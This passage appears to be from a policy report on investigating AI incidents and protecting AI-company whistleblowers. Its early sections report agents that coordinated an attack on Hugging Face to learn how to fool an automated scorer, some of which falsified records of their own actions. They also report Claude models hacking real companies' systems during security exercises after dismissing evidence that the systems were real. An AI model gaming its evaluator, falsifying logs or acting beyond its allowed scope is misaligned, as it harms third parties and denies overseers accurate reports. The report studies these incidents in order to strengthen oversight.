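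Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had planned. It had scheduled one two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report.

METR took no payment, as usual, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. METR's private report had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

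### What the inquiry found, and why it was "brief"

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas the first accounts of the attack had described them as stealing the answers to a test. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This motive is more worrying than theft because a company can stop theft by guarding the answers better, but that wouldn't stop agents from working together to deceive whoever is checking them.

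The agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Some experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They found no sign of large ones, but they might not have been able to detect a large and skillful falsification.

METR's investigation was brief, as the report's title indicates. Three people had six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than they could read in that time. They had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the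 agents doing the reading had lied.

The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the transcripts available to them covered the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the main message board. The broad finding of a large, coordinated attack is therefore well supported. The account of what the agents were thinking is less firm because it depends more on summaries written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

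By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims, so the shared release date does not imply that METR endorsed it.

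### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems in three incidents. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic discovered the intrusions by looking for them. It managed to reach two of the three affected organizations and reported that neither had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

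Anthropic then agreed to an investigation by METR on better terms than OpenAI had given. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it.

The inquiry helped uncover a fourth incident before it properly began. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed, and found the incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

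Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now thinks Claude dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real because that evidence stood in the way of the task. When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. An outside investigator might have challenged the first explanation sooner, but Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it publicly.

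So far, there are no independent results to compare with Anthropic's account. As of 5 November, METR's *Updates* included no report on the Claude incidents.

### Candor and its price

Investigators depend on people telling them things that could be used in court or in a newspaper. Let A be what a company loses by admitting an incident, X what it loses if it stays silent and outsiders find out, and p the chance that they do. For a company that cares only about money, silence pays when

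A > p × X

Suppose admitting an incident costs a company $50 million, and being exposed after a cover-up costs it $200 million. Staying silent is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If a reporting system with limited immunity cut the cost of admission to $10 million, silence would be cheaper only if that chance were below 5%.

OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent about the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had already called the FBI. But OpenAI reportedly knew about the German website incident for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Near misses that never leave a company's own network are the easiest to hide. Anthropic's disclosure shows that companies sometimes report what nobody else has noticed, although Anthropic may have expected questions after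 OpenAI's announcement.

Admitting fault after an incident has become legally riskier since the summer. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, a suit OpenAI calls meritless. Altman declined an invitation to the hearing, where Senator Josh Hawley argued that a company whose AI causes damage should pay for it.

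Hawley's principle is fair to victims, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the next incident. But its lawyers also have a reason to keep engineers from talking. Aviation has a workable compromise, in which courts cannot admit the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages but victims can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let investigators write frankly without giving the company immunity.

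Individual investigators face the same problem. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

Investigators who need a company's invitation also have to consider future invitations. METR admitted that this affected its drafting and its negotiations over redactions, as it had with its four-company report. In this case, it did not want to discourage other companies from calling in outsiders. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

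### What a permanent body would add

Arnold and Llerena want a federal agency modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate serious AI incidents. Clearly defined events would trigger an investigation, which would be limited to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but their job is to find out whether someone broke the law, not how to prevent a repeat.

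Such an agency could have chosen its own dates in the Hugging Face case and asked about safeguards and training. It could have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records as soon as Hugging Face raised the alarm, and examined the German website in the same inquiry. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all hacked third parties, and an agency with access to all three companies could compare the cases and look for a common cause. Above all, it could make recommendations and check a year later whether they had been followed, which METR had no mandate to do at OpenAI.

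Speed is the main practical difficulty. Major NTSB investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB partly addresses this by publishing preliminary facts within about a month, and METR likewise suggests quick, narrow inquiries before longer ones. The other difficulty is staffing, since the agency would compete with everyone else for the same few hundred specialists. Arnold and Llerena would let it bring in outside experts such as METR, who would enter a company under the agency's legal authority and so would not depend on the company's goodwill to return.

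## Legal protection for employees who report

Auditors, oversight boards and investigators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and employees can lose their jobs for doing so. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, such as dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone because they made a report. In the earlier inequality, these laws mainly raise d, because staff often know about a skipped safeguard before anyone else. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures suggest that insiders are a good source, but they don't show how many would have kept quiet without legal protection.

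### The parts of a protection law

A whistleblower has to meet every requirement of the law, so one narrow definition can defeat an otherwise strong claim. The law may cover only employees, or it may also cover contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also specifies what they may report and to whom. For example, a whistleblower may be protected when sending a letter to the attorney general but not when sending the same letter to a newspaper.

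Whistleblowers can be protected even if their report turns out to be wrong. Most laws require a reasonable belief, meaning that someone with similar expertise would have thought the same in the circumstances. Others require only good faith, which an honest but careless person could meet.

Employers can retaliate against workers without firing them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which rewrote the state's general Whistleblower Act with effect from 2025, covers any action that "could dissuade a reasonable worker" from reporting. Its examples include interfering with the person's next job and threatening to contact immigration authorities.

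The burden of proof often decides the case, because employers rarely admit why they dismissed someone. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Suppose a researcher reports a danger, and a month later the company dismisses them for copying files to a home computer. If the researcher shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company will need more than a written rule against copying files. Records showing that it dismissed other people for the same thing would help.

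The last two parts are the remedies, such as back pay or getting the job back, and whether an employee can sign these rights away in a contract.

### Dangers that break no law

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees only when they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of a law or regulation (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*), and a serious AI danger may not breach any. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the tests in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal.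 Employees of AI companies had criticized the same gap in ordinary whistleblower laws in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

SB 53 became law a few months later and protects employees who report some dangers that break no law. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, defined almost exactly as in the Illinois act: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, in one of a few kinds of incident. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage, so an employee who reported them might still have no protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that can guide terrorists in building and using conventional explosives. Such a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths, but the bill's list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. LawAI was criticizing an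 early draft, but the final version has the same gap.

General laws in two other states are broader. The Illinois Whistleblower Act covers any "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", with no minimum number of casualties. New York's general law also covers dangers to public health and safety, according to Ganz and Koch. An AI company's employee in Illinois may therefore get more protection from the general law than from the section written for AI.

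The European Union's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) defines a breach to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules", even if they are technically legal. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection would extend to reports about the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the act on the same day.

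In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of both illegal acts and dangers. It was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments to it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The table compares these laws. The Illinois column combines the 2026 act, which is not yet in force, with the general act it amends.

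| Part | California § 1102.5 | California SB 53 | Illinois | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | 2026 act: the same safety staff. General act: all employees and some contractors | Employees, the self-employed, suppliers' staff, directors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
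| What they may report | Violations of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety rules | 2026 act: as in SB 53. General act: violations or any substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including acts that defeat a rule's purpose | Violations of federal law related to AI; poor responses to a danger; security flaws |
| To whom | Government; managers; colleagues who can investigate | Attorney general; federal authorities; managers; safety staff who can investigate | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency agency. General act: also board members | Company channel or public authority; the public in limited cases | Attorney general; regulators; police; Congress; managers |
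| Belief required | Reasonable | Reasonable | 2026 act: reasonable. General act: good faith | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Retaliation | Action within 90 days of a report presumed retaliatory | Not defined | Anything that could dissuade a reasonable worker | Any act or omission that causes unjustified harm | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and other discrimination |
| Proof | Report contributed; employer must then justify itself | Same | Employer wins if its reasons had nothing to do with the report | Employee shows a report and harm; employer must then justify itself | Report contributed; employer must then justify itself |
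| Remedies | Damages; legal fees; fines up to $10,000 | Early court order; legal fees; remedies in other laws | Job back; back pay; up to $20,000 more | Set by each country | Job back; double back pay; damages |
| Can a contract waive the right? | No, but there is an exception for trade secrets | No | No | No | No |

### An engineer whose test was cut short

Suppose an engineer is testing whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test should last four weeks, but managers stop it after nine days to release the model before a rival releases its own. The company's published safety framework promises testing only "where appropriate", so the company has broken no law. The engineer has signed an agreement to keep all test information confidential, but writes to the state attorney general.

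Section 1102.5 protects the engineer only if the engineer reasonably but mistakenly believed that the company had broken a law. If the framework had promised four weeks of testing, stopping early would have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. So when a company promises less in its framework, its employees have fewer violations to report.

SB 53's separate protection for reports of danger might help. The engineer clearly does safety work, and the company cannot use the confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report. But the danger must be "specific and substantial", and an unfinished test shows only that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If the model had done alarmingly well in the first nine days, the engineer would have a good case. If the results had been unremarkable, the company could argue that the engineer had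 only a general worry. The law therefore gives more protection to employees who have found a danger than to those whose managers stopped them from looking. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting employees who report that a company ended a required or planned safety test early, even without evidence of danger.

Illinois's general act protects employees more broadly because it requires only good faith and sets no minimum scale of harm, but the danger they report must still be specific.

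The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks. Ending a test early might defeat the purpose of that requirement even if it complied with the wording, so the engineer could have a claim in Europe. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, advises that the directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on the office's confidentiality for protection.

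Under the federal bill, the engineer would have to show that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. The company would reply that nine days of testing was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues support the bill overall but want to delete this phrase, which is new to federal whistleblower law, because an employer could use even a cosmetic response as a defense. Their objection is persuasive, since the engineer is disputing the quality of the company's response.

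### When the witness is not an employee

The result changes if someone else saw the managers stop the test. The next table assumes that each person works where the law applies and reports to a public authority, and that the early results were alarming.

| Law | Safety engineer | Engineer who runs the servers | Self-employed tester | Employee of an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5 | No, unless they reasonably suspect a violation | Same | No | No protection from the developer |
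| California SB 53 | Probably | No | No | No |
| Illinois general act | Probably | Probably | Depends on working arrangements | No protection from the developer |
| EU directive | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Federal bill | Yes, if the company's response was inadequate | Same | Same | No |

SB 53 covers only "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who runs the servers may know when a test ended and who ended it, but has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. An early draft also covered contractors, but the final version doesn't.

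In Illinois, a self-employed tester counts as an employee unless they are free from the company's control, have an independent business, and do work that is either outside the company's usual business or done away from its premises. An independent tester might therefore be protected while working in the company's offices but not while doing the same job from home.

In the United States, outside evaluators have the least protection. A METR employee working at Anthropic, for example, is not Anthropic's employee, and METR is not its paid contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial law, as a precedent. Many early whistleblowers under the act lost their cases because they worked for a subsidiary of the company concerned. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries,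 and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also protected contractors' employees.

The EU directive already goes much further. It covers people who learn of a breach at another organization through their work, and it can also protect their employer. Protecting the employer is important because a developer that cannot dismiss an evaluator's staff can still stop working with the evaluator.

SB 53 also does not protect employees who report to evaluators. It protects reports to managers, some colleagues and public authorities, so an OpenAI employee who told an embedded assessor about the shortened test would not have its protection for that conversation. The AI-specific section of the Illinois act has the same gap, even though the act requires companies to hire auditors. Adding auditors and embedded assessors to both laws' lists of protected recipients would be simple, and would improve audits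 as well as protect employees.

### Confidentiality agreements

Companies often require employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements drew lawmakers' attention to both. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to risk a lawsuit.

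The federal bill provides that its rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". This would help an employee who had already reported, but a company could still give new staff a frightening contract that it could never enforce. SB 53 is better here because it forbids companies even to enter into a contract that prevents a protected report. It also requires them to tell safety staff about their rights, either by displaying a notice or in writing once a year. Neither rule clearly stops a company from using vague wording that only discourages reports. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying the US securities regulator's rule against impeding people from contacting it, which applies even if no one was silenced.

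These laws do not cancel the rest of the agreement, so the engineer could still be in breach of contract for giving the test results to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent, as the EU directive does. Ganz and Koch do not recommend this for American law because it has no precedent there, although they were among the people who proposed it for the federal bill.

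### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies worry that a broad law would let employees take valuable secrets with them. LawAI agrees that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

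Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect sensitive information by limiting who may receive a report. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. This is a reasonable compromise, since an official can investigate a danger without publishing the company's methods.

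Federal law still has a gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and our engineer does not suspect one. If the company sued over trade secrets in the test results, the engineer could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation under SB 53, but SB 53 does not define retaliation. Employees who report a lawful danger therefore need immunity for confidential reports, as well as protection from dismissal.

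Companies also fear mistaken or malicious reports. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes wild accusations, and the "specific and substantial" requirement excludes most speculation about distant harms. SB 53 also lets a company discipline a whistleblower for unrelated misconduct, even while a court order protects them from retaliation. Some mistaken reports will still qualify for protection and take up the company's time. But a law that protected only correct reports would silence most employees, because they can rarely be certain before an investigation.

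### What the engineer stands to lose

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which they usually earn over several years. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The federal bill would double back pay, but it does not state whether back pay includes shares, and courts have not settled the question.

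Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $250,000 and is due another $900,000 in shares over the next three years. The company dismisses the engineer, who spends a year out of work and loses $1.15 million in salary and shares. Double back pay on the salary alone is $500,000, or about 43% of the loss. If the court also doubled the $300,000 of shares due that year, the award would be $1.1 million, nearly the full loss. The engineer might recover the rest as other damages, but would have to decide whether to report without knowing how much the court would award.

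Under SB 53, a court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order is more useful than a payment years later because an engineer who keeps the job can also keep earning shares, and a foreign employee may avoid losing a work visa. The federal bill does not directly address the threat of losing a visa.

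The penalties are small for the companies. A California employer faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation under section 1102.5, according to the law firm Shouse Law. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum penalty of 1% of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

### Anonymous channels inside the company

SB 53 and the Illinois act require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This could get the engineer's concern past the managers who stopped the test.

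Anonymity protects employees less in a small team. If only six people knew that the test had ended early, managers could probably guess who reported it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the reporting channel independently of executives and company lawyers, and let employees write to it directly. A quarterly report may reach the directors after the model is on sale.

Raising concerns is part of the job for safety staff, so an employer might argue that the engineer's warning was ordinary work and not a protected report. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument by covering reports "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", but SB 53 has no such wording.

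### Can the regulator do anything?

Ganz and Koch argue that an agency receiving reports about AI needs technical experts, or quick access to them. An official who cannot tell a routine test failure from a serious one may ignore the report or overreact. They also want deadlines for a reply, since people who expect nothing to happen are unlikely to report. SB 53 sets no such deadline for California's attorney general, but it requires the office to publish an anonymized summary of reports each year, starting on 1 January 2027. This should give the first official indication of how many reports the office has received.

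If the shortened test broke no law, even an expert attorney general could not sue over it, though the office could pass the report to the legislature, the governor or a federal agency. In the earlier inequality, whistleblower protection has raised d, but e may still be close to zero. With d at 0.20, e at 0.05 and L at $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million, far below the $20 million saved by skipping a safeguard. Protection for employees who report dangers that break no law therefore works best alongside an agency with the power to demand more testing or delay a release.

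The EU's AI Office comes closer to this because it enforces the AI Act and specializes in AI. Its reporting tool has a secure inbox through which staff can question an anonymous whistleblower, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and report on its response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Those deadlines are reasonable for an ordinary investigation, but managers who cut a test from four weeks to nine days could release the model long before the engineer heard the office's decision.

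## What happens when insiders speak

Whistleblower laws are worth having only if they lead more people to report and companies then behave better. The AI industry has had too few public cases to test either effect. Other industries have had thousands, many of them about fraud, which economists have studied closely.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and had 216 cases left after excluding smaller companies and suits that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it. Employees had exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, 7%.

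The employees' share is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers. Part of the gap may arise because Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the scandal. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, they may have credited the reporter, so the employees' true share could be higher.

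In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have more chances to earn a reward this way. The difference remained after controlling for other features of the industries, but healthcare is unusual in many ways, and the controls can't account for all of them.

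Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees affected how often they exposed fraud. This is discouraging for laws that protect employees of AI companies, but the evidence is weak because employees exposed only about 37 of the 216 frauds. A comparison of so few cases before and after the act could easily miss a real improvement.

### Larger awards and cheaper job losses

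Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to an experiment. They studied more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012, a period when three appeals-court decisions made such suits more rewarding in some parts of the country. They compared the courts bound by each decision with those that were not.

The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit there 36.5% longer, and the share it joined and the share that settled both rose slightly. If the extra money had mainly attracted bad cases, the department would probably have dropped them quickly and settled a smaller share.

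Large increases in unemployment benefits make losing a job less harmful without paying anyone to report. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after such increases, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was strongest at companies where retaliation was more likely. A summary of what appears to be an earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. That figure is an extrapolation, since no law prevents every dismissal, but it suggests that fear of losing their jobs keeps employees from making many valid complaints.

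### What became of the whistleblowers

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the named employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities, but there were only 17 of them. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group, and their results were less bleak. More than a third of employee whistleblowers said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% reported no retaliation. People who sue have a reason to describe their treatment as bad, and the lawsuits leave out anyone who reported a problem internally and stopped there.

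To measure the longer-term effect on income, the researchers compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred income from the neighborhood where each person lived. The average whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, which is more than ten years of such losses. But in an earlier paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of cases ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing.

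For a typical American employee, $140,000 was about three years' pay, but it is about three months' pay at the median that Anthropic's engineers report.

### Evidence that companies behave better

More reports and settlements show that authorities detect more misconduct, but companies could still be breaking the law as often as before. Deterrence is harder to study than detection because nobody can count undiscovered frauds.

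The best-known estimates concern the SEC's award program, which Congress authorized in 2010. When a whistleblower's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who found that the program made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely, depending on the calculation. Chicago Booth also describes separate work by Lee, who put the reduction at about 7% and found a similar figure for state versions of the False Claims Act. The evidence that the program reduces fraud is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much. The program also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the awards may not account for the whole reduction.

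Jetson Leder-Luis studied whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, using claims from 1999 to 2016. A law firm's summary, whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, reports that such suits save the government about ten times what it recovers in settlements. If so, most of the benefit comes from stopping fraud rather than recovering money. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed the wider literature on awards in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called the evidence "rather encouraging".

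All of this concerns illegal conduct, and in most of the cases a court or agency could also estimate the harm in money. Many of the dangers that worry AI employees involve neither illegal conduct nor harm that can be estimated this way.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

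These agreements put pay for past work at risk, whereas dismissal takes away future pay, so even someone with a better job waiting had a strong reason to sign. Employees of private companies are especially exposed because they often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, which gives the company some power over them after they leave.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 has since required an anonymous internal channel, but it does not protect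 employees who go public.

Confidentiality agreements remained a general problem after OpenAI's retreat. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, cite a March 2026 government report which found that broad agreements discourage employees from reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule against such agreements, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

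### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Nobody disputes that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, or that Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

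A month earlier, the technology news site *The Information* had reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes later Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. The company came to suspect the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages on the Signal app. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats.

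The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts on X. OpenAI replied with a public statement, a staff memo and comments to reporters. The table compares the two accounts.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, and calls the stated reasons a pretext | An investigation found that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, each more than once |
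| Did contact with outside evaluators play a part? | Korbak says the company gave his communication with METR as the only reason. Balesni says it told him he talked too much to outside safety groups | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Did they leak secrets? | They deny being the source for the Astra article. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property | It has not said publicly what they disclosed |
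| What about an executive's email? | Wang says the company dismissed her for opening it. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it | It has not discussed this publicly |
| Did speaking out about safety matter? | Yes | No. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the memo says |

The accounts differ less than they first appear to. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the letter's statement that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He therefore did share material, and the dispute is about whether he removed enough. Korbak agrees that he talked to METR and says that doing so was his job. Outsiders can't judge either case without the messages and the rules in force at the time, which are not public. Korbak also says OpenAI gave him no details and put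 nothing in writing. If that is true, he could not properly answer the accusation.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons for firing members of its safety team (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), refers to "a thorough investigation". But the company investigated its own employees, and no outsider has published a review of its findings.

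Press reports up to late October mentioned no lawsuit over the dismissals and no official finding. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand answers. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, withheld judgment because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. He added that no law he knew of protected disclosures to private safety groups, and that probably none should. The researchers could make a claim more easily if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for warning its own managers.

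### A real violation can still be a pretext

An employer can have two motives at once. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff, 10 of whom are outspoken critics. Two of the critics and 8 of the other 40 have broken a confidentiality rule, which is one in five of each group. The company searches the messages of all 10 critics but only 5 of the other staff. It can expect to catch 2 critics and 1 other person, and it dismisses all three.

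A critic had a 20% chance of losing their job, while everyone else had a 2.5% chance. Each dismissal still looks fair on its own, because each person did break the rule. To discover the difference, a court would need the company's records of whom it searched, why it chose them and what it did about other people who broke the same rule.

An even-handed search could also find more violations among critics, because safety researchers who disagree with their managers may talk to outside experts more than their colleagues do. According to the letter, Korbak had been trying to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He therefore knew a lot about the subject of the leaked article and had reason to care about it, so OpenAI's search for the source would have reached him early whether or not it was honest.

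Other OpenAI cases have the same difficulty. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Several disputed dismissals are more worrying than one, but to establish a pattern we would also need to know how many employees raised concerns and kept their jobs.

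### How a dismissal silences other people

Employees who stay have to guess why their colleagues left. The engineer in the earlier example would lose about $1.15 million in salary and shares if dismissed. If the engineer thinks a warning carries a 1% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of giving one is $11,500. If three colleagues leave without a clear explanation and the engineer's estimate rises to 10%, the expected cost rises to $115,000. The increase is the same whether or not the three had broken a rule, because the engineer doesn't know.

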